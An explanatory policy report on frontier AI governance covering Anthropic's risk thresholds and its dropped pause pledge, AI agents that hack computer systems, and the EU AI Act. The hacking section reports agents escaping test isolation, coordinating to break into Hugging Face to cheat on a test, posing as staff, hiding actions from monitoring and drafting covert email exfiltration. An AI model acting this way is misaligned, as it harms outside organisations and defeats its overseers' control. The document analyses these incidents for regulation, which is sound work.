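The company that wants to sell a model usually decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. Outside testing can partly check that decision. For example, SecureBio tested ChatGPT agent's biological abilities for OpenAI, according to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*. But safeguards can be harder to check than capabilities. A critic wrote in *ChatGPT Agent*, a review of the same launch, that nobody outside OpenAI could disprove a claim that the company had met its security standard.

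Outside reviewers of Mythos 5.1, a later Anthropic model, agreed with the company that it probably hadn't reached CB-2, but in *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* they objected to how Anthropic reached that conclusion. Its expert tests may have involved fewer than ten people, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. The reviewers estimated that human participants in one automated test had two to ten times the model's resources, which could make the model look weaker than it is. They also found no sign that Anthropic had asked a third party to assess these risks, although it had done so for other kinds of risk. Their agreement is only partly reassuring because they had to rely on what Anthropic had published.

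Anthropic's February policy requires outside review of the company's risk reports only if a report covers a model that could greatly accelerate AI research and the public version omits important information. Dangerous biological ability alone doesn't trigger the requirement. The British government has since set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, which might provide more independent expertise. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, the lab has £100 million from the government and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, so much of its money may come from companies whose models it would need to judge.

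### Thresholds that move

A company that assesses its own models can also change the threshold it assesses them against. In February 2026, Anthropic set its CB-2 threshold at the point where a model could significantly help attackers such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" develop novel weapons. It changed the wording on 26 May and calls the change a clarification. Under the new wording, a model must be able to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of such a weapon, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*.

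Two weeks later it judged that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but said the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. That comes close to the February wording. Mythos 5 might still not have crossed the old threshold, which also required a novel weapon with potential for damage far beyond COVID-19. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the change affected the outcome.

A company can have good reasons to revise a threshold. Drafters write thresholds for systems that don't exist yet, and a vague description can make a company apply heavy safeguards to the wrong models. To show that it didn't revise a threshold merely to avoid a safeguard, the company could judge its next model under both the old and new wording and publish both results. It could also announce revisions well before testing any model they might affect.

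### The pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company would have had to pause if it could not put the required protections in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.0 of the policy dropped this general pledge. An executive told TIME that making commitments alone made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

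The policy argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the world may be no safer. Anthropic also said that one company might be unable to achieve the strongest safeguards alone, and that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped. It now separates what it will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

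This argument uses "marginal risk" in a different sense from an uplift trial. The trial compares people who have AI with people who don't, while Anthropic's policy compares its own models with the risks that other developers' models already pose. Each of five similar companies could therefore say that it adds little risk, even if the five together add a great deal. As a partial safeguard, if such a comparison plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and its oversight trust must both approve the risk report, which must also discuss the competitors.

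Critics regard the change as a broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that some now consider safety commitments from AI companies worthless. That goes too far, since Anthropic installed the ASL-3 safeguards when its policy required them and has promised to maintain or improve them. In April, Anthropic (2026) also clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks that appropriate. But outsiders can rely much less on a freedom to pause than on a duty to do so, particularly when stopping would be expensive.

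Version 3.0 kept a duty to delay when Anthropic has a clear lead, or when all its leading competitors can show that they have contained catastrophic risk. The duty applies only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic for now identifies by their ability to speed up AI research. A model could therefore cross CB-2 without triggering it. Anthropic would then owe protections at least as strong as ASL-3 across more uses. It recommends a tougher standard to the industry for such a model, including protection against well-resourced thieves, but does not promise to meet that standard alone.

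## AI agents that break into computer systems

AI hacking went from beginner exercises to documented break-ins in about two years. It involves two separate risks. In a directed attack, a person uses an AI agent to break into somebody else's systems. In an undirected attack, an agent breaks in without being told to while working on another task. Directed attacks had reached stage 4, documented harm, by November 2025. Undirected attacks reached it in 2026, and most of the agents known to be responsible were in testing or training at the time.

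### From exercises to espionage

In August 2024 California was debating a bill on catastrophic AI harms, including cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. US Representative Zoe Lofgren objected that it focused on hypothetical risks, which was fair for hacking by agents working alone. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) later noted that the best models of spring 2024 "could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks", according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. Criminals could already use chatbots to write fraudulent emails, but an attack in which an agent did most of the work was still at stage 1.

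In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in at a few decision points. A few of the attempted break-ins succeeded. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical evidence for anyone to check its estimate. But even if the agent's share was much smaller, the successful break-ins put directed attacks at stage 4. Claude Code was sold to the public, so a rule for released products could have covered this case.

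AISI's tests then showed agents completing whole attacks by themselves. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), published in May, reports that a newer version of the model finished that simulation in six of ten attempts. The newer version also finished a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first simulation in three of ten.

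The simulated networks were small and undefended, and each attack began with the agent already inside. The results are therefore weak evidence of how an agent would fare against a bank whose security team watches for intruders. On these results, the capability to take over a weakly protected network without human help belongs at stage 2, because Anthropic had restricted who could use Mythos Preview.

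### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running a difficult hacking test on several models, with reduced safeguards so that it could measure what they could do. It intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of what followed to a research model that the company never intended to release, and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had released.

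The agents got around both restrictions. They left messages for one another on a shared internal system, pooled their work and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to find material that would help them pass the test. They obtained some private data. METR, which reviewed the incident with Redwood Research, another research organisation, counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, of which about 700 joined the attack. Meanwhile, other agents gained full control of a cluster of research computers on OpenAI's own network.

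Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company publicly accepted responsibility two days later.

The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier methods the longer they worked. Most of the agents had already obtained the answer by cheating but had misread how OpenAI scored the test, so the attack gained them nothing. One agent described the attack in its written reasoning as "arguably unauthorized" and then returned to the goal.

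Outside reviewers have checked only part of this account. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The account of May and June, when the first warning signs appeared, comes largely from OpenAI's own investigation.

OpenAI had treated the research model as stage 2, capable but isolated, but an agent had first reached the internet on 26 May. Undirected attacks had therefore been at stage 3 for more than six weeks before the break-in. A hacking risk stays at stage 2 only while the model cannot break out of its isolation. An ordinary agent has only the access that somebody gives it, but a system that is good at hacking may obtain more by itself, so an inventory of the agent's permissions would not have revealed the problem.

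The computer scientist Stuart Russell called the July events a significant loss of control, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. A United Nations scientific panel uses "loss of control" to mean that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. OpenAI failed to constrain its agents for at least 11 days, so the events fit at least part of that definition. Bengio's 2025 definition also requires that people have no clear path to regaining control. OpenAI began stopping the test on the day of the alarm, so under that stricter definition loss of control was still an anticipated risk.

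### Other agents that left their tests

Anthropic was affected as well as OpenAI. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models, one of them internal, had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) summarises further escapes that AISI and OpenAI disclosed in early August. One agent used false identities to plant malware, and another broke into a real website.

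Some attacks that no one directed began with ordinary tasks. Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026) relays a New York Times report of at least four more cases in which OpenAI's agents hacked or tried to hack government and university websites. In the May case, the agent's task was to retrieve data. YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026) describes an Australian investigation into an agent that read non-public files on a government server and wrote files to it.

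In October the research company Trajectory Labs tested how agents behave when a task is impossible. It asked them for the official answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist and repeatedly told them not to give up. About 40 agents began probing the live website of Epoch AI, which runs the mathematics benchmark used in the test. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* reports that they sent 487 messages to Epoch's staff in three hours, sometimes posing as employees. Trajectory Labs moved the test to a copy of the website, but agents returned to the real one. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) states that the agents accessed no private data. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch did not verify this.

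It is unusual to give an agent an impossible task and order it to persist, so the test can't show how often Gemini agents would attack a website in normal use. But the July hacking test also included tasks that no model had solved, and a company could easily give an agent an impossible task without realising it.

The following table places five undirected cases on the four stages.

| When (2026) | Who ran the agents, and why | System | Result | Stage |
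|---|---|---|---|---|
| April to July | Anthropic, hacking tests | Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model | Break-ins at three organisations | 4 |
| July | OpenAI, hacking test | Mainly an unreleased research model | Break-in at Hugging Face | 4 |
| September | OpenAI, training | An unreleased research model | Contact with an outside chatbot | 3 |
| October | Trajectory Labs, test of behaviour | Gemini 4 Argon, according to Trajectory Labs | Attempts on Epoch AI's website | 3 |
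| October | An independent researcher, hacking test | An agent using the ARTEX tool | Customer data taken from WorkOS | 4 |

In the last case, a security researcher was testing ARTEX, a free tool that lets AI agents plan and carry out attacks. WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) explains that the researcher's agent escaped its test environment and reached an internal tool at WorkOS, which provides services to software developers. The researcher deleted the data. WorkOS admitted that weaknesses in its own security had contributed to the incident.

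Criminals and spies have deliberately used ARTEX in attacks. Its author published it on 26 July 2026 for authorised security testing, and attackers adopted it within weeks, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026). The security company CrowdStrike found that one group linked to China had used it against more than 200 organisations in 11 days. CrowdStrike confirmed activity inside only nine of them, and a person still steered the agents at important points. Google's researchers called the current use of such tools unsophisticated but effective. The author has since withdrawn the code, but other users had already made more than 12,000 copies, so ARTEX is as hard to recall as an open-weight model.

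### Rules that begin at release

A rule limited to released products would not have covered the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's internal model, or the model that OpenAI was training in September. It might also have done little about GPT-5.6 Sol, because a company can follow a rule about a model's public version and still run the same model internally with fewer safeguards.

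The two best-known AI laws in force in July 2026 treated internal use differently. The EU AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, so a model that OpenAI never meant to sell probably fell outside most of its duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. But it defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The known harm from the break-in at Hugging Face was far below those thresholds.

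General law may cover what these statutes leave out. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew that OpenAI was responsible. Its chief executive then said he saw no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Intent matters because the main US computer crime statute generally requires knowing or intentional unauthorised access. A prosecutor would find it hard to prove that OpenAI intended an attack it had not noticed.

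California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November for creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Neither ground is specific to AI or depends on the release of a product. Bonta alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

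Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation (Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*). If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000, a small sum for OpenAI, though the court might count many more violations. Bonta has also asked for an order that would make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from them (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*). The order would probably matter more than the penalty, but even if Bonta wins, both would come after the harm.

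Extending AI laws to internal use at the largest developers would close only part of the gap, because Trajectory Labs was testing another company's model and the ARTEX researcher was testing a free tool. A rule that covered only hacking tests would also be too narrow, because the agent that tried to break into a government site in May was retrieving data. The duty could apply to anyone who runs, for any purpose, an agent that has shown a certain level of hacking ability. That person would have to isolate the agent or monitor it closely, and warn any outsider whose systems it entered. Attackers would ignore such a rule, so it would reduce undirected attacks much more than directed ones.

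### How far a rule can fall behind

AISI measures a model's hacking ability by how long a human expert would need to do the tasks that the model can complete. For example, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of tasks the best models could complete was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months.

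If task length keeps doubling at a steady rate, it grows over a rule's lead time by a factor of 2 raised to the power of the lead time divided by the doubling time. By the time a rule with a 24-month lead time takes effect, task length would have doubled three times at the slower rate, making tasks 8 times as long. At the faster rate, it would have doubled about 5.1 times, making tasks about 34 times as long.

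| Lead time of the rule | Growth if task length doubles every 8 months | Growth if it doubles every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |
| 12 months | 2.8 times | 5.9 times |
| 24 months | 8 times | 34 times |

Small changes in the estimated doubling time greatly change the growth projected over two years. When AISI left out one model at a time, the estimate ranged from 4.1 months, which implies 58-fold growth over that period, to 5.0 months, which implies 28-fold growth.

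Suppose legislators had started drafting a rule when Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, with its 16-minute tasks in mind. After 24 months, AI agents would be handling tasks of about two hours on the slower trend and about nine hours on the faster one. By May 2026, Mythos Preview had completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. It reached eight-hour tasks in eight months, while the faster trend would have taken about 23 months. AISI doesn't know whether this is a new trend or a single jump, and six tasks are too few to tell.

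AISI's figures make the danger look greater than it is. A system that completes tasks 34 times as long isn't 34 times as dangerous, because the tasks cover only some of the skills that a real attack requires and nobody defends the targets. Security teams can also use the same models to find and repair flaws before attackers find them.

Other features of the measure can make it understate the risk. AISI limits how much text a model can process on each task so that it can compare models over time. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a task length. The test also measures agents one at a time, while the attack on Hugging Face combined the work of hundreds. Task length also doesn't indicate whether an agent will attack something without being told to, as agents did in the July incident but not in the espionage campaign.

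The arithmetic is therefore more useful for choosing the type of rule than for predicting harm. A statute's list of dangerous skills may be badly out of date before the statute takes effect. A duty to test each new model and isolate it as strictly as the results warrant adjusts as models improve, much like companies' conditional commitments on biological weapons. That duty still depends on good tests, and AISI's own are already too easy for the best models.

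### Pauses after the event

OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August, almost a month after accepting responsibility for the attack. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that the company paused some training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" threshold for hacking in the company's safety framework. The pause was therefore partly a response to harm and partly a precaution.

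Another escape followed on 20 September, when a research model in training used a configuration error to gain limited internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of agents look for ways out of its research environments. The agents found weaknesses in almost all of the few services that OpenAI had left connected to the network after July for purposes such as logging, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without internet access.

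Judging by the 11 days, a company can probably introduce some useful safeguards far faster than a legislature can require them. OpenAI was late mostly because it did not recognise the danger, since it could have tested its isolation the same way in June.

But outsiders can't tell how well the new safeguards work. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing emails to an unauthorised recipient, though the agent never ran them. OpenAI also decided for itself when each pause began and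 ended.

### Did the warnings justify earlier rules?

Bonta's complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and notes that OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. A general warning is weak evidence of foreseeability, because it would have been equally true in years when no model could attack anything. OpenAI's own records from May are much stronger evidence. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour behind the attack emerged in the company's research environment more than two months earlier. In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet. The people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

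The break-in at Hugging Face came 46 days after the first unintended internet access. A law requiring developers to investigate every escape and report it to an outside body would have had a reasonable chance of stopping the attack in that time, without anyone having to predict what the agents would do next.

For a rule to apply in May 2026, however, legislators with a lead time of 24 months would have had to start work in May 2024, when the best models were struggling with beginner exercises. With a lead time of 12 months, they would have had to start in May 2025, six months before Anthropic reported the espionage campaign. If they had waited for that report and then taken 24 months, the rule would have applied from November 2027. The British government did publish evidence of how fast capabilities were growing. In *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture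 yet*, its adviser Jade Leung called the institute's first trends report the most robust public evidence so far from any government body. But the institute's first estimate of the doubling time, in November 2025, also came too late for a rule with either lead time to apply in May 2026.

Early rules would therefore have had to rely on forecasts, which were better for directed attacks than for undirected ones. Researchers had known for a decade that AI systems sometimes cheat to get a higher score, but OpenAI's example from that period was a boat in a video game that repeatedly collected the same targets and never finished the race. Few legislators would have inferred from it that an agent might break into another company.

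Some precautions were justified even without foreseeing that AI agents would break into computer systems. A laboratory that tests hacking tools has good reason to isolate them, watch for escapes and tell anyone affected, whether the danger comes from the agent, a careless employee or a thief. These duties would have been a small burden even if models had stopped improving in 2024. A ban on such tests, or a requirement to run them with every safeguard switched on, would have been much harder to justify, because governments and companies use the results to decide how to protect people.

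Requiring developers to isolate their agents might have achieved little by itself, because OpenAI thought it had already isolated its own. A legislature would have done better to require developers to test their isolation regularly and report failures. By December 2026 members of Congress were discussing mandatory incident reports, continuous independent evaluation and a "kill switch" for certain companies' systems, according to CityNews' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), but they had not agreed on which to pass.

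## The EU AI Act

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the European Union (EU) AI Act already required developers of the most advanced models to assess the risk of losing control of them. The Act's first draft, from April 2021, dealt with software that does a single task, such as sorting job applications. Legislators added rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations, and lawyers and officials now disagree about whether those rules apply to a model that a company is still testing.

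### Categories based on use

The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, sorted AI systems by use in its 2021 proposal. The proposal banned a few practices, including social scoring by public authorities. It classed systems as high-risk if people used them for sensitive purposes such as recruitment, credit scoring or border control, or if they were safety components in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. Companies selling high-risk systems would have to manage risks, check their training data, keep records and allow for human oversight. Users would have to be told when they were talking to a chatbot, and deepfakes would need a label. The proposal added no requirements for most other software, such as spam filters.

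*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) explains why these categories suited AI built for a specific task. The developer of a recruitment tool can hold back some past cases with known outcomes and check how well the tool predicts them. Because the tool does only one job, the tests can cover the situations in which people will use it, and another team can repeat them. Tools for recruitment, lending and tenant screening also raise similar fairness concerns, so one set of duties can cover them all.

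A general-purpose model doesn't fit this scheme because the same model can screen job applicants, draft contracts and write children's stories, and each use has different risks. Its developer can train it to predict text without knowing how customers will use it. Wang and colleagues add that a model's score on a general test often doesn't predict how well it will do a particular job.

The Commission could have addressed general-purpose models in its 2021 proposal, because OpenAI had been offering GPT-3 to outside developers since June 2020, but the proposal had no rules for them.

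### The chapter on general-purpose models

National governments, which negotiate EU laws in the Council, noticed the gap in rules for general-purpose systems before ChatGPT existed. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, proposed an article on these systems. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and six days later the Council adopted its position. The position would have extended some of the duties for high-risk systems to general-purpose ones, but it left the details for later.

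ChatGPT was already famous when the European Parliament voted in June 2023, and members wanted to impose duties on the developers of the models behind such systems, regardless of how customers used them. That November, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead, because they feared binding duties would hold back European developers. Negotiators reached a compromise in December 2023, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

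Under the compromise, every company that provides a general-purpose model must document it, give information to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider must also test it, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the harms that concern the Commission, including biological and chemical incidents, hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

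The Act kept its original categories alongside the new chapter. For example, if a company builds a recruitment tool on a general-purpose model, the model's developer has duties under the new chapter, and the tool's provider has the duties that apply to high-risk systems.

### The threshold of 10²⁵ operations

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic calculations such as additions and multiplications. A common estimate of this number is:

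training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments that the model learns from. For each token, a computer performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Training operations | Threshold |
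|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical smaller model | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Below |
| Hypothetical larger model | 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Above |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Below |

The smaller hypothetical model would cross the threshold without any more parameters if its developer trained it on about 24 trillion tokens.

Legislators had practical reasons to base the threshold on training compute. A developer can calculate it before training starts, so it has time to notify the Commission and prepare safeguards. Larger training runs had generally produced more capable models, and in 2023 there was no agreed test for dangerous capabilities. The Commission expected the threshold to cover the most advanced models of the time, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini.

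Wang and colleagues accept that computing power is easy to define and measure, but they call such technical properties poor proxies for many harms. They recommend regulating uses and effects instead. That advice works for recruitment and lending, but less well for the Hugging Face attack, which came mainly from a model that had no customers and no intended use outside OpenAI.

Two technical changes have also weakened the measure. The first is that developers now sell models that reason at length before answering, as OpenAI's o1 has done since September 2024. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a 70-billion-parameter model needs about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations for a 1,000-token answer. If it first reasons for 99,000 tokens, it needs 100 times as many operations. The extra operations can greatly improve the answer, but they don't count towards the threshold because they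 take place after training, although the training that teaches a model to reason does count.

Training has also become more efficient. DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Training it therefore took about a third of the computation set by the threshold, although its developers reported results comparable to those of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of about 5 to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, developers could match a 2023 model trained with 10²⁵ operations by using 1.25 × 10²⁴ operations two years later.

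The threshold can also cover too many models. As developers' budgets grew, more models exceeded it. By June 2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30, some of which were no longer among the most capable.

These weaknesses are less serious because the threshold only creates a presumption of systemic risk. The provider of a model above it can argue that the model doesn't pose such a risk. The Commission can also designate a model below it as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as test results, number of users, autonomy and access to tools. But providers of models below the threshold don't automatically have to notify the Commission, so officials first have to find out that such a model is dangerous.

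### Rules without systems and systems without rules

Parts of the Act described systems that nobody ran. The Act bans AI that uses subliminal techniques to manipulate people into significant harm, and its explanatory text gives brain–machine interfaces as one way to do this. In 2024 brain implants were still in small medical trials, and no company sold an AI product that manipulated people through one. The ban also covers deceptive techniques that an ordinary chatbot could use, so it could apply to systems that already existed.

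The explanatory text also mentions models that copy themselves and problems with human control. Loss of control was still at stage 1 in early 2025, after the Act had entered into force, but by July 2026 OpenAI's agents had met at least part of one definition of it. According to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, said it had correctly anticipated agents going rogue. The dates support his claim, although he has an interest in defending a law he helped negotiate.

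This rule was better preparation than the Parliament's 2017 definition of a smart robot because it requires developers to assess a type of harm, whatever kind of model causes it.

The Act offers much less on ordinary company agents. Before August 2026, the European Commission called its regulatory thinking on AI agents "only preliminary". Kurtz and Krawiecka name two gaps in AI laws generally: the tools that agents use, and who is responsible when several agents work together. They don't test this claim against the Act's provisions, but the Commission's admission gives it some support.

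The high-risk duties still apply if a company uses an agent to reject job applicants. But the online shop's refund agent described earlier wouldn't be high-risk, because paying refunds isn't on the Act's list. The shop would mainly have to make sure customers know they're dealing with AI.

Companion chatbots are also missing from the high-risk list. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 members of the Act's Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society, were still discussing whether to work on companions or agents.

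The list covers elections better. It includes systems intended to influence how people vote, so it could cover a campaign chatbot that persuades voters by text. California's law on election deepfakes would not have covered such a chatbot.

### Estimates of what compliance costs

The Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that meeting the high-risk requirements would cost €6,000–7,000 for an average system worth €170,000. Verifying compliance could add €3,000–7,500. Together, these costs are about 5–9% of the system's value.

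The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposed much of the proposal, published far higher estimates the same year. It predicted that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years, and that a small company with €10 million in turnover could pay up to €400,000 to introduce one high-risk system. Researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies, who had helped prepare the Commission's cost study, objected that the think tank had misused their figures. Much of the €400,000 was for setting up a quality management system from nothing, which many companies wouldn't have to do. The Commission also expected only 5–15% of AI systems to be high-risk.

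All these figures are forecasts from 2021, before legislators added the chapter on general-purpose models, so they are a poor guide to what the final Act costs. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which amends the Act, states that the burden has been heavier than expected, but the passage gives no figure.

### How the EU can update the Act

The Commission can change some parts of the Act through delegated acts, which take effect unless the Parliament or Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. The Commission can use these acts to raise or lower the threshold of 10²⁵ operations or supplement it with other measures. It can also add uses to the high-risk list if they are at least as risky as those already there.

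But the Commission can add a new use to the high-risk list only if it belongs to one of the list's eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Companionship doesn't belong to any of them, so the Parliament and Council would have to amend the Act to add companion chatbots, as they would to ban a new practice. The Commission must review the bans and the high-risk list every year, but it can only propose such amendments.

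Codes of practice are easier to revise. Independent experts drafted the code for general-purpose models, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Companies can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. X signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta did not sign, but it must still comply with the Act and show in another way that it does.

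A code can be more specific than a statute. It could, for example, explain how to isolate an agent during a hacking test. But it can't create a duty that the Act doesn't contain, so it would not settle whether the Act applies to such tests.

### The 2026 Omnibus

The high-risk rules also depend on technical standards, which give companies a recognised way to show they comply. European standards bodies finished these later than planned, and several countries were slow to set up the authorities that would supervise companies. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause.

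On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that also covered other digital laws. The AI part entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Most of the high-risk rules would otherwise have applied six days later, so companies had to prepare for a deadline that might change.

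| Rules | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on systems that make sexual deepfakes | None | 2 December 2026 |

The Commission had wanted the high-risk rules to start 6 or 12 months after it confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available. The Parliament and Council chose fixed dates, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. Fixed dates are easier to plan for, and standards bodies can't delay the rules by working slowly. But if the standards are late again, companies will again face a deadline without them in 2027.

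The Omnibus also narrowed some duties. AI in a regulated product no longer counts as a safety component if its only purpose is, for example, convenience or better performance. Software that saves energy in a lift would be exempt, but software that stops the doors from closing on someone would not. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they must take measures to support that understanding. Machinery moved from the Act's full high-risk rules to separate machinery rules, which the Commission must update with equivalent requirements, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*.

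Shortly before the Commission published its proposal, 127 civil society organisations called the planned digital package the biggest rollback of digital rights in EU history. In January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities supported simpler rules but raised concerns about the delay and opposed weakening the AI literacy duty.

The critics of the delay have a good argument, because employers and banks already use AI to assess people, so the delay mainly affects protection against present risks. The rules on recruitment will apply more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them. The rules on loss of control became enforceable first, although no system in 2024 fit the scenario they address. Laws on discrimination and data protection apply in the meantime, but they don't require the same checks before a company sells a system.

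A company can't easily prove compliance when nobody has settled what counts as proof, so the missing standards justify some delay, but not an equal delay for every duty. An employer, for example, doesn't need a technical standard to tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system, so legislators could have kept that requirement on its original date.

The exemption for older systems may also outlast the delay. A high-risk system on sale before the new date generally has to meet the full requirements only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company could therefore start selling a system in November 2027 and keep the exemption by avoiding major improvements.

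### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but according to EUbusiness they have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market into compliance. The European Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Its AI Office can now demand information and access to models, require safeguards, order a model off the market and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. The Commission prefers to start with technical discussions and use these powers if those fail.

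On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in the informal discussions. The other asked developers of advanced models about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release.

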